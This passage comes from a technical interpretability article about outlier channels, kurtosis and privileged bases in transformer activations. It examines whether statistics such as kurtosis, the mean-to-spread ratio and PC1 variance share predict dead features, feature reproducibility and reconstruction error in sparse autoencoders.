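
Per-token kurtosis tests this expectation. If each feature (a property of the text that the model represents) points in a random direction, kurtosis should be about 3, however strong or rare the features are. An average well above 3 therefore shows that the basis is privileged.

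Individual channels can carry distinct information without high kurtosis. If each channel held one feature whose strength followed a Gaussian distribution, the kurtosis would be 3. Elhage and colleagues consider this case unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most tokens.

### Rotating a model during training

The random rotation lowered kurtosis to almost exactly 3 in Elhage and colleagues' 200-million-parameter model, which confirms that the metric works as intended. This result does not explain why training favours the original axes, and they tested two possible explanations.

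The first possible cause was LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and per-channel scales both depend on the axes. The researchers replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector. The model performed just as well, and its kurtosis was similar or slightly higher. This rules out the axis-dependent parts of LayerNorm as the cause, but not normalisation itself.

The other explanation was that computers lose precision to rounding when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate channels. To test this, the researchers rotated the weights of a trained RMSNorm model. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and it changed by much less than it varies between random seeds. So rounding doesn't make the original axes necessary for running the model.

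It could still matter during training, so they also trained two models with fixed random rotations built in:

- With a shared rotation, the model applied one rotation whenever a block read from the stream and reversed it whenever a block wrote back. All the blocks worked in the same coordinates, but the stream used different ones.
- With independent rotations, each read and write had its own rotation, so no two blocks worked in the same coordinates.

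Both models learned as well as the ordinary one, and kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3. A transformer evidently doesn't need outlier channels in the stream to perform well.

With a shared rotation, the kurtosis of the vectors entering the feed-forward blocks, measured after the rotation, was about as high as in the ordinary model. With independent rotations, it was only slightly above 3, mostly in early layers. A single block therefore has little effect, and large outliers develop only when many blocks share the same axes.

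The shared-rotation model is also a real example of the converse failing, because it has a strongly privileged basis but its residual stream has a kurtosis of 3. Measuring only the residual stream would not reveal that the basis is privileged.

### Testing Adam directly

These experiments left Adam as the strongest suspect, although Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved its role.

The direction of Adam's step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have a gradient of (3, 4). In the simplest version of Adam, with no averaging and no $\epsilon$, both weights move by $\eta$, so the step points along (1, 1), about 8° away from the gradient. If we rotate the coordinates so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), only one weight moves, and the step points exactly along the gradient. Plain gradient descent takes the same step in both cases.

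*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect inside attention. Attention scores depend only on the product of the query and key weights, so rotating both sets of weights together doesn't change the model's output. Two models that differed only by such a rotation diverged at the first step of training with Adam, and by the end their query-key products differed by 56%. They did not diverge when trained with gradient descent. The experiment confirms that Adam depends on the axes, but it doesn't show that this dependence creates outlier channels, because the rotation acts inside the attention heads and the experiment tracked weights.

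A later experiment tested the link to outliers by training the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. The training text was TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories. Excess kurtosis in the residual stream rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so longer training wasn't enough to create outliers.

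This is strong evidence that Adam was necessary for the outliers in that model. It is weaker evidence about which property of Adam matters, since SGD also lacks Adam's ability to make large updates to weights with small gradients. The SOAP results from He and colleagues isolate the role of the axes better, because SOAP keeps that ability but applies it in rotated coordinates. Kurtosis fell sharply with SOAP but stayed well above its minimum in the standard design, so Adam may not be the only cause.

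### Special axes, readable channels and aligned features

Even if Adam fully explains the privileged basis, it is easy to read too much into the term. Three claims often get run together:

- **The axes are special.** The channels have different statistics from random directions.
- **A channel is readable.** Someone who looks at when a particular channel is large can say what it responds to.
- **Features align with channels.** Each feature the model uses lies mostly in one channel or a few.

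High kurtosis is evidence that some channel axes are special, but it doesn't show that individual channels carry distinct information. Kurtosis can be close to its maximum even when the largest channel has the same value for every input and so carries no information about the text.

Perfect alignment is compatible with almost any kurtosis. For example, a layer could have 768 channels, each of which equals 1 when the text has one particular property and 0 when it doesn't. Every channel is then readable and every feature is aligned, but the kurtosis depends entirely on how many properties are present at once. A token with half of the properties has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value, while a token with 8 of them has a kurtosis of 94.

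### The same model with different kurtosis

Rotating a model's activations shows most clearly that kurtosis describes coordinates as well as content. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *ButterflyQuant*, write the basic identity as

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{Q}^\top)(\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{Q}$ is a rotation or another orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles. Because $\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q}$ is the identity matrix, rotating the activations and the weights together leaves the output unchanged.

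The table gives an example with four channels and one output. Here $\mathbf{Q}$ is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude. It consists of four copies of a smaller matrix $\mathbf{B}$, one of them with its signs reversed, and a factor of one half:

$$\mathbf{Q} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix}\mathbf{B}&\mathbf{B}\\\mathbf{B}&-\mathbf{B}\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{B} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

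| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Original weights | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Rotated activations | 11 | 9 | 11 | 9 | |
| Rotated weights | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 26 |

Channel 1 originally holds 99% of the energy. After the rotation, no channel holds more than 30%. The output is still 26, and multiplying by $\mathbf{Q}^\top$ recovers the original activations exactly.

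The effect on kurtosis is much larger at realistic widths. If a token has 1,024 channels, with one equal to 100 and the rest Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, its kurtosis is about 840. A random rotation reduces it to about 3.

Real models behave the same way. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, measured the inputs to the weight matrices that read from the residual stream of LLaMA-2 7B. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers, and a random rotation reduced it to about 3 in all of them. The model's full-precision output didn't change. (To make this work, one first has to move the learned scales of each RMSNorm layer into the weight matrix that follows it.)

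Kurtosis even depends on how the channels are rotated. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* reports that in Qwen3-4B, the input to the last matrix of the feed-forward blocks had an excess kurtosis of 5.86 after 19 groups of 512 channels were rotated separately, but −0.10 after one rotation across all 9,728 channels. Rotating the groups separately can spread an outlier only within its own group. Both versions compute the same function before quantisation.

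Rotations can also create outliers in a model that had no outlier channels. Suppose the token vectors in a 768-channel layer have equal lengths and an average cosine similarity of 0.8. If we rotate the stream so that channel 1 points along the average token vector, that channel will hold at least 80% of the energy, and channel-RMS kurtosis will be at least $768 \times 0.8^2$, or about 490.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes the related point that, in an idealised class of networks, a general change of coordinates can turn every channel into a mixture of all the original ones without changing the function the network computes. The original and transformed networks then represent the same things, even though no channel in one matches any channel in the other.

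### What outlier channels do

To learn what the channels of a particular trained model do, which a rotation argument can't show, researchers set channels to zero (ablation) and see what changes.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, did this in the last layer of eight language models. They ranked the absolute values of all the layer's activations over 50,000 text fragments and counted a channel as an outlier if its median value was in the top 1%. The table shows the effect of setting all the outlier channels to zero. "Size" is how many standard deviations the outlier channels were above the average magnitude, and "distinct tokens" is how many different tokens the model predicted over the whole dataset.

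| Model | Outlier channels | Size | Accuracy before → after | Distinct tokens before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 9.8 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 9.6 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama-8B | 12 | 11.9 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 10.8 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 8.8 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
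| OPT-13B | 4 | 29.1 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 17.2 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable-12B | 23 | 9.2 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

Ablating the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%, so outlier channels matter in six of the models. In the first five, removing them also made predictions more varied, because these channels make common tokens such as "the", "a" and "in" more likely. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outlier channels in Pythia-12B, it predicted 195 different tokens, compared with about 7,250 when they kept 36 random channels.

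The outlier channels act much like a constant. When Pythia-12B predicted "States", its outlier channels raised the score of "the" by about as much as when it predicted "the", but the other 5,084 channels outweighed them. In these five models, the outlier channels therefore have an identifiable function but contribute little information about the context.

The size of the outlier channels also didn't reliably predict their importance. OPT-13B and Gemma-9B had by far the most extreme outlier channels of the eight models, but removing them did almost no harm. In OPT-13B, the channels' effects on the scores of common tokens nearly cancelled out. Stable-12B depended heavily on its outlier channels, but removing them made its predictions less varied, so they must do something other than favour common tokens.

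Outlier features can become more important while their number falls. At step 4,000 of Pythia-12B's training, 38 channels met the definition, and ablating them lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. By step 64,000, only 21 channels met it, but ablating them lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

Outliers earlier in the network seem to serve different functions. Qiu and colleagues argue that channels that are large on most tokens act through the normalisation layers. Raising one channel makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, so the model can use that channel to control their scale. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) favours the hypothesis that outliers act as scaling factors in attention over the hypotheses that they act as fixed or context-dependent biases. Tokens with outliers have unusually small value vectors, so attending to them adds little to the residual stream.

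*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) describes a more informative role for outlier features. Some tokens attract attention from a run of other tokens, and the model adds the same outlier-based change to each token in the run. This change acts as a tag that later layers can use to find those tokens again. Unlike a constant, the tag carries information about the text, but kurtosis can't distinguish the two.

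### Are the largest channels easier to interpret?

*Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) makes the best case that individual channels carry distinct information. Roh, Cho and Kim ranked channels by average magnitude on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, then looked at which tokens produced the largest values in the top channels. In Gemma-2-2B, channel 1068 was largest on function words such as "the" and "is", channel 1046 on numbers and mathematical symbols, and channel 2106 on biological terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". Consistent with this, channel 2106 had a variance of 80 on biology questions and 34 on mathematics questions.

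Some of these channels are important to the model. Zeroing the top-ranked channel for each subject lowered Gemma's average accuracy from 56.5% to about 45% and Qwen3-8B's from 73.3% to 35.8%. The effect was partly specific to the subject. In one comparison, zeroing a highly ranked channel for the subject being tested lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while zeroing a channel with the same rank for another subject lowered it by 1.9 points.

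Roh and colleagues also zeroed each of Gemma's 2,304 channels in turn to find the most damaging one, which caused an average loss of 14.6 points. That figure is probably too high. Each subject had only 50 test questions, so a single answer is worth 2 points, and the worst of 2,304 results will look bad partly by chance. The ranking by magnitude avoids this problem because it used separate questions.

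The interpretation of the largest channel, 334, is less certain. Roh and colleagues describe it as a marker of the topic because it responds strongly to "biology" in biology questions and "mathematics" in mathematics questions. But its average magnitude on biology questions was 115, about 100 times that of the average channel. In one question about lipids, it reached 147 on "biology", 121 on "the" and 116 on a question mark. On the token that marks the start of the text, it was 2,044. The topic changes the channel by perhaps a quarter of its usual value, and removing that variation would leave nearly all of what kurtosis detects.

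Lists of tokens can also make almost any direction look meaningful. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which people looked for patterns in the sentences that most activated a direction in BERT's final layer. They found a pattern for 80% of the channels and 82% of random directions, but for only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The samples were small (25 channels and 33 random directions), but there is no sign that channels were easier to interpret than random directions.

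*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also found, using automated scoring, that residual-stream channels were no more interpretable than random directions. But both results mostly describe ordinary channels. Only a few of the hundreds or thousands of channels are outliers, so the average interpretability score would barely change even if every outlier had a clear meaning.

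Testing whether large channels are more interpretable would require scoring large channels, ordinary channels and random directions in the same way. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) uses a suitable procedure on the updates that feed-forward blocks add to the stream. A language model describes a channel from the 20 contexts where the channel is most active, then scores how well that description fits the next 20. The procedure is repeated after a random rotation, and with descriptions shuffled between channels to penalise vague ones. If the right description scores 0.60 and a shuffled one scores 0.20, the channel's specificity is $(0.60-0.20)/(1-0.20) = 0.50$. Grouping these scores by channel magnitude would show whether large channels are more interpretable. The evidence from Roh and colleagues suggests that some large channels are interpretable, but not that they are more interpretable than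 the rest.

### Do features line up with channels?

Sparse autoencoders test more directly whether features align with individual channels, because they search for feature directions without assuming that these lie along the axes. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found that no residual-stream channel in Claude 3 Sonnet was strongly correlated with the features the autoencoders learned. High kurtosis in the residual stream would therefore be a poor reason to study channels one at a time.

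*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, an early replication of Anthropic's work on sparse autoencoders, studied a one-layer model with 2,048 neurons in its feed-forward block. Each learned feature direction has a weight for every neuron, and the study took the kurtosis of those 2,048 weights. This measures whether a feature is concentrated in a few neurons, whereas per-token kurtosis measures whether a token's activations are concentrated in a few channels. The setting also differs because the feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special by design.

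Almost all the features had kurtosis above the Gaussian level, so they weren't random directions. Yet about 92% of them were spread over many neurons, with the top ten neurons for each feature accounting for less than 35% of its squared weights. Only about 4% were mostly in a single neuron.

These results are compatible because kurtosis is very sensitive to modest departures from a Gaussian. Suppose 20 of a feature's 2,048 weights have magnitude 5 and the rest are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The kurtosis is about 6, which is 27 standard errors above the Gaussian value of 3, but the ten largest weights account for only 10% of the sum of squared weights. According to the replication, the autoencoder may also have added noise to its directions, in which case the model's real features could be more concentrated than they appear.

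A direction can also matter to a model without being a channel or having a fixed position. In 2026, Guda organised the residual stream around the direction of the token that a model was about to predict, which changes with every prediction. Scrambling the high-variance directions around it changed the output at token 1.2 on average, compared with token 22.9 for a random set of directions. The random directions presumably carried much less variance, so scrambling them was a smaller disturbance, and the comparison may exaggerate how special the high-variance directions are. The predicted token's direction is 84 to 87° from the main axes of variation, which Guda considers striking. But a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions would typically be within about a degree of 90°, so the predicted token's direction is slightly more aligned with those axes than chance would predict.

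## Do the metrics predict how well sparse autoencoders explain a model?

Very high channel-RMS kurtosis is a sign that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have trouble with a model's activations. Low kurtosis is much weaker evidence that they won't, because the directions that cause trouble can be spread over many channels. The mean-to-spread ratio and the share of variance along one direction better predict particular SAE problems, but neither predicts an SAE's overall quality.

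### What an SAE does and how it can fail

An SAE tries to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. In its simplest form it computes

$$\mathbf{z} = S\big(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a token's activation vector, $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned bias and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction. The vector $\mathbf{z}$ has one entry per learned feature, and the function $S$ sets most of these entries to zero. There are usually several times as many features as model channels. In a TopK SAE, the most common type in the studies below, $S$ removes negative entries and then keeps only the $k$ largest. Each column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature.

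An SAE can fail by having dead features, which are never active on any input and so waste part of the dictionary. Its features can also be poorly reproducible. If a second SAE trained on the same activations from a different random seed learns different features, it is hard to argue that the features belong to the model. An SAE can also have a large reconstruction error, which researchers usually report as the fraction of activation variance the SAE fails to explain.

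Low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) explains a model well. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen, or nearly frozen, at random values. Some of these versions matched the fully trained SAEs on reconstruction error. One scored 0.88 on an automated interpretability test, compared with 0.90 for its fully trained counterpart.

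### How offsets kill features

Simon and colleagues found almost no dead features when they trained an SAE on GPT-2, but 72% when they trained one with the same settings on AlphaFold3. They trace the difference to constant offsets, which they measure with the mean-to-spread ratio

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation vector and $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ contains each channel's standard deviation over tokens.

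At the start of training, the biases are zero and feature $i$ has a random encoder direction $\mathbf{w}_i$ of length 1. Its value before $S$ is

$$\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{\mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every token, while the signal depends on the input. Suppose one channel always equals 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large channel has a shift of 10 and a signal with a standard deviation of about 1, so it is active on every token. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the shift is −10 and the feature is never active.

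The fraction of features that die this way follows from $\gamma$. The projection of a fixed vector onto a random unit vector is roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation equal to the vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across features, and a typical feature's signal has a standard deviation of $\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ across tokens. In a test on $N$ tokens, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26.

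A feature never gets above zero if its shift is below $-C\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing this threshold by the standard deviation of the shifts gives

$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

The width $d$ cancels, so the formula applies to models of any size.

In a TopK SAE, a feature also has to be among the $k$ largest of $n$ on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is high, the features with the largest shifts take these $k$ places on almost every token. The threshold then rises from zero to the level that only a fraction $k/n$ of the shifts exceed, $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations. The fraction of features that are never among the $k$ largest becomes $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$. The table evaluates both formulas for an SAE that keeps 64 of 8,192 features.

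| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK formula is only accurate when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the 3% is a rough estimate.

Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for features that never get above zero and 0.89 for those that TopK never selects. The layers come from only 19 models, so they are far fewer than 454 independent tests, but the relationship also held within families of models. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of the protein model ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of their features were dead at the start, as the formula predicts.

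The researchers normalised each token's activations before computing these values of $\gamma$. Without that step, a few very long token vectors can inflate $\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert$ and hide the offset. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, layers with a higher unnormalised $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead features (correlation −0.61).

### Subtracting the mean

Dead features can revive during training, but slowly if the offset is large. A feature stuck below zero gets no gradient of its own, so it can revive only once the SAE's bias has learned the mean. In synthetic data with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

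How quickly dead features recover also depends on the absolute length of the mean vector, which $\gamma$, kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio (MMR) don't measure. This length is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in layer 9 of ESM3. About 98% of features were dead at the start for both models. After the same amount of training, 98% were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3.

Starting the bias at the average activation (mean-centring) removes the shift before training. This reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. In layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead at the end of ordinary training. An extra loss term to revive dead features lowered that share to about 25%, and mean-centring kept it near zero throughout training.

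The surviving features were also better. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching feature in ESM3. An SAE with 8,192 features matched 73 concepts without centring and 127 with it. A centred SAE with 2,048 features matched 100, more than the uncentred SAE four times its size.

Mean-centring failed on the genomic model Evo1, where 73% of features were still dead at the start and about 58% after training. Just 4 of its 4,096 principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, account for 99% of the variance. On every token, TopK selects the features that happen to point along those directions, whatever the mean is. PCA whitening, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, left no features dead at the start, but it made the SAE give minor directions as much weight as major ones.

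The choice of average can also matter, because a few extreme tokens can pull the ordinary mean away from most tokens. In layer 3 of DINOv3-B, subtracting the ordinary mean raised initial death from 57.6% to 91.7%, while subtracting the geometric median, which extreme tokens affect much less, reduced it to zero.

Dead features are mostly avoidable in language models. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, but for many protein and vision models, even the best settings left most features dead. In a plain-language summary, they report that 50 to 95% of features go unused for many networks. Most attempts to remove outliers concern language models, where even a perfect measure of offsets would have few dead features to predict.

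### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Delisle and Tan studied a different problem, which does affect language models. They trained several SAEs with different random seeds on middle-layer activations from each of ten models. They ranked features by importance, meaning how much the model's loss rose when they set a feature to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a feature in one SAE as shared with another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of any feature in the other.

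In GPT-2, the most important features were unexpectedly less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. About 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan trace this to the dominant direction that massive activations create, which is the first principal component (PC1). An SAE can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and a token has a value of $a$ along it. One feature that points along the axis can reproduce the value exactly, with an activation of $a$. So can two features that point 60° above and 60° below the axis, each with an activation of $a$:

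$$a\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.87\end{pmatrix} + a\begin{pmatrix}0.5\\-0.87\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}a\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vertical parts cancel. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly, so it does not favor the single feature. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the "vertical" direction can be almost any direction, and SAEs trained from different seeds end up with different ones.

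The same example shows why these arbitrary features look important. Removing one feature of the pair breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error. Three quarters of the error's squared size is perpendicular to PC1. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature perpendicular to PC1. This did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

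### The reported error can hide most of the real error

The dominant direction also makes reconstruction look better than it is. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The total fraction of variance unexplained is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

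$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

If PC1 holds 90% of the variance, the error on the remaining variance is about ten times the reported error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888%, so the predicted factor is about 890. That explains why the Qwen SAEs described earlier looked almost perfect but missed a third of the variance outside PC1. The measured factor was within 0.2% of the prediction in every model.

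To fix both problems, Delisle and Tan removed each activation's component along PC1, trained the SAE on the remainder, and added the component back to the reconstruction. They call this a PC1 bypass. The table compares it with standard SAEs. "Shared" is the percentage of the 50 most important features that have a match in another run.

| Model | PC1 share | Total error | Error outside PC1 | Reduction with bypass | Shared, standard | Shared, bypass |
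|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 33.9% | 6.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 2.2% | 5.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 1.2% | 87.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.8% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The bypass greatly improved the reproducibility of the top features in every model that had a problem, but outside Qwen it only slightly improved reconstruction. The damage from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction fell by 44% in Qwen and by at most 11% in the other models. Reproducibility across the whole dictionary hardly improved, staying between 44% and 68%, because only about 1% of features help reconstruct PC1.

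The bypass had mixed effects on interpretability. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each of the 100 most important features and another use the description to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. The bypass raised the score for Pythia-1.4B from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.73, but lowered the score for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.84 to 0.74. Classifiers that used 20 SAE features to sort texts by topic or sentiment did about equally well with and without the bypass.

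PC1's share of the variance therefore predicts precisely how misleading the total error is, but it predicts poorly how good the SAE is. GPT-2 has both a higher share and a lower error outside PC1 than either Gemma model. Across the nine models with complete figures, the rank correlation between the share and the error outside PC1 is only about 0.4, which could easily be chance with so few models.

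### Gemma, Llama and the choice of SAE

The share predicts reproducibility better, with exceptions. Across the ten models, its correlation with the sharing rate of the top 50 features was −0.93. The two Gemma models have the lowest shares and no reproducibility problem, which fits the explanation. But Llama-3.1-8B has almost the same share as GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, and its top features were about seven times as likely to recur as theirs.

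Delisle and Tan explain that Llama's massive activations occur almost entirely on a special token at the start of the text. The features that rebuild PC1 are active almost only there, so they account for less of the total damage when removed. Leaving out the first position reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen. However, PC1's share also falls from 97% to 4% in GPT-2, which has one of the worst reproducibility problems, so concentration at the first position can't be the whole reason for Llama's better result.

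However, the results depend on which tokens are counted, so a single value of $w_1$, like a single value of kurtosis, is not a fixed property of a model. When Delisle and Tan left the first position out of the importance ranking in GPT-2, the sharing rate of the top 50 rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. In Gemma-2-2B, PC1's share falls from 77% to 9% if the text is processed without the usual starting token.

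The results also depend on how importance is defined. Setting a feature to zero is a drastic change if the feature is normally large. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with another value that the same feature takes elsewhere, 83% of GPT-2's top features recurred even without the bypass, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did.

Reproducibility also depends on how the SAE is trained. In the example with two features at 60°, their activations add up to $2a$, compared with $a$ for the single aligned feature, so a penalty on total activation favours the single feature. Adding such a penalty to the GPT-2 SAEs raised the sharing rate of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. SAEs that use this penalty instead of TopK had rates of 95% or more in all eight models tested, including Qwen. A statistic of a model's activations therefore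 can't predict reproducibility unless the kind of SAE is also specified.

Preprocessing can also remove the reconstruction problem. Qwen Scope is a public set of SAEs trained without extremely long activation vectors. On all tokens, the SAEs' error outside PC1 is typically about 99 times their total error. Without the roughly 0.8% of tokens that have extreme vectors, the ratio is about 1.03 in early and middle layers.

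### The same kurtosis, opposite problems

Neither study tested channel-RMS kurtosis or MMR as a predictor of SAE quality, but a worked example shows what they can and can't distinguish. It uses a layer with 1,000 channels, 999 of which vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives several possibilities for the last channel, and one case with ten large channels. MMR is averaged over tokens.

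| Large channel | Channel-RMS kurtosis | MMR | $\gamma$ | PC1 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1,000 | 998 | 1,480 | 32 | 0.1% |
| Varies around zero with standard deviation 1,000 | 998 | 1,180 | 0 | 99.9% |
| About 31,600 on one token in 1,000, otherwise ordinary | 998 | 52 | 0.03 | 99.9% |
| Ten channels fixed at 316 | 100 | 470 | 32 | 0.1% |

In the first two rows, the large channel has the same root-mean-square size, so kurtosis is identical, and MMR differs by only about a fifth. Yet the two layers would cause opposite problems for an SAE. With the channel fixed at 1,000, the formula predicts that about 99% of features in a TopK SAE with 64 of 8,192 active would be dead at the start. Subtracting the mean would fix this completely, and the reported reconstruction error would be accurate because a constant has no variance. With the varying channel, there is no mean to subtract.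 The error outside PC1 would be about 1,000 times the reported error, and features could still die for the same reason as in Evo1.

Real models can differ in the same way. GPT-2's middle layer has a $\gamma$ below 1 and almost no dead features, but its top features are among the least reproducible. AlphaFold3 has a high $\gamma$ and a severe problem with dead features, and its variance is not unusually concentrated.

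The third row is closest to a massive activation. As in the earlier example of a rare spike, averaging over tokens removes most of its effect on MMR but not on kurtosis.

In the last row, the offset is spread over ten channels. Kurtosis is a tenth of its value in the first row, but $\gamma$ and the predicted number of dead features are almost unchanged. Judged by kurtosis, an intervention that turned the first layer into this one would seem to remove 90% of the problem, but it would not help the SAE.

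Simon and colleagues say kurtosis measures spikes on individual tokens, not the constant offsets they study. This is too simple for the channel-RMS version, because the offset in the first row raises it just as much as a spike does.

Higher kurtosis of one channel over tokens even goes with fewer dead features (those stuck below zero), because the rare extreme values that raise kurtosis can also push an otherwise dead feature above zero. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with the 4.3 expected for Gaussian values. Simon and colleagues found that layers with an excess kurtosis above 0.5 had 5 to 9% fewer dead features than their formula predicts.

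### High kurtosis is a warning, but low kurtosis is not an all-clear

Very high channel-RMS kurtosis does guarantee a large $\gamma$, a large PC1 share, or a combination of the two. A channel's energy is its squared mean plus its variance. Its squared mean can't exceed $\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2$, and its variance can't exceed the variance along PC1, which is $w_1\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert^2$. The largest channel's share of the energy is therefore at most

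$$p_{\max} \le \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2 + w_1\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert^2}{\lVert\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert^2+\lVert\boldsymbol{\sigma}\rVert^2} = \frac{\gamma^2 + w_1}{\gamma^2+1}.$$

Kurtosis divided by the width is the sum of the squared energy shares, which can't exceed the largest share. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{1-w_1}{1+\gamma^2} \le 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Kurt}}{d}.$$

If kurtosis is 90% of its maximum, the right side of the inequality is 0.1. Then $\gamma$ is at least 3, PC1 accounts for at least 90% of the variance, or both $\gamma$ and PC1's share of the variance are moderately high. The inequality applies when $\gamma$ and $w_1$ are computed from the raw activations on the same tokens as the kurtosis.

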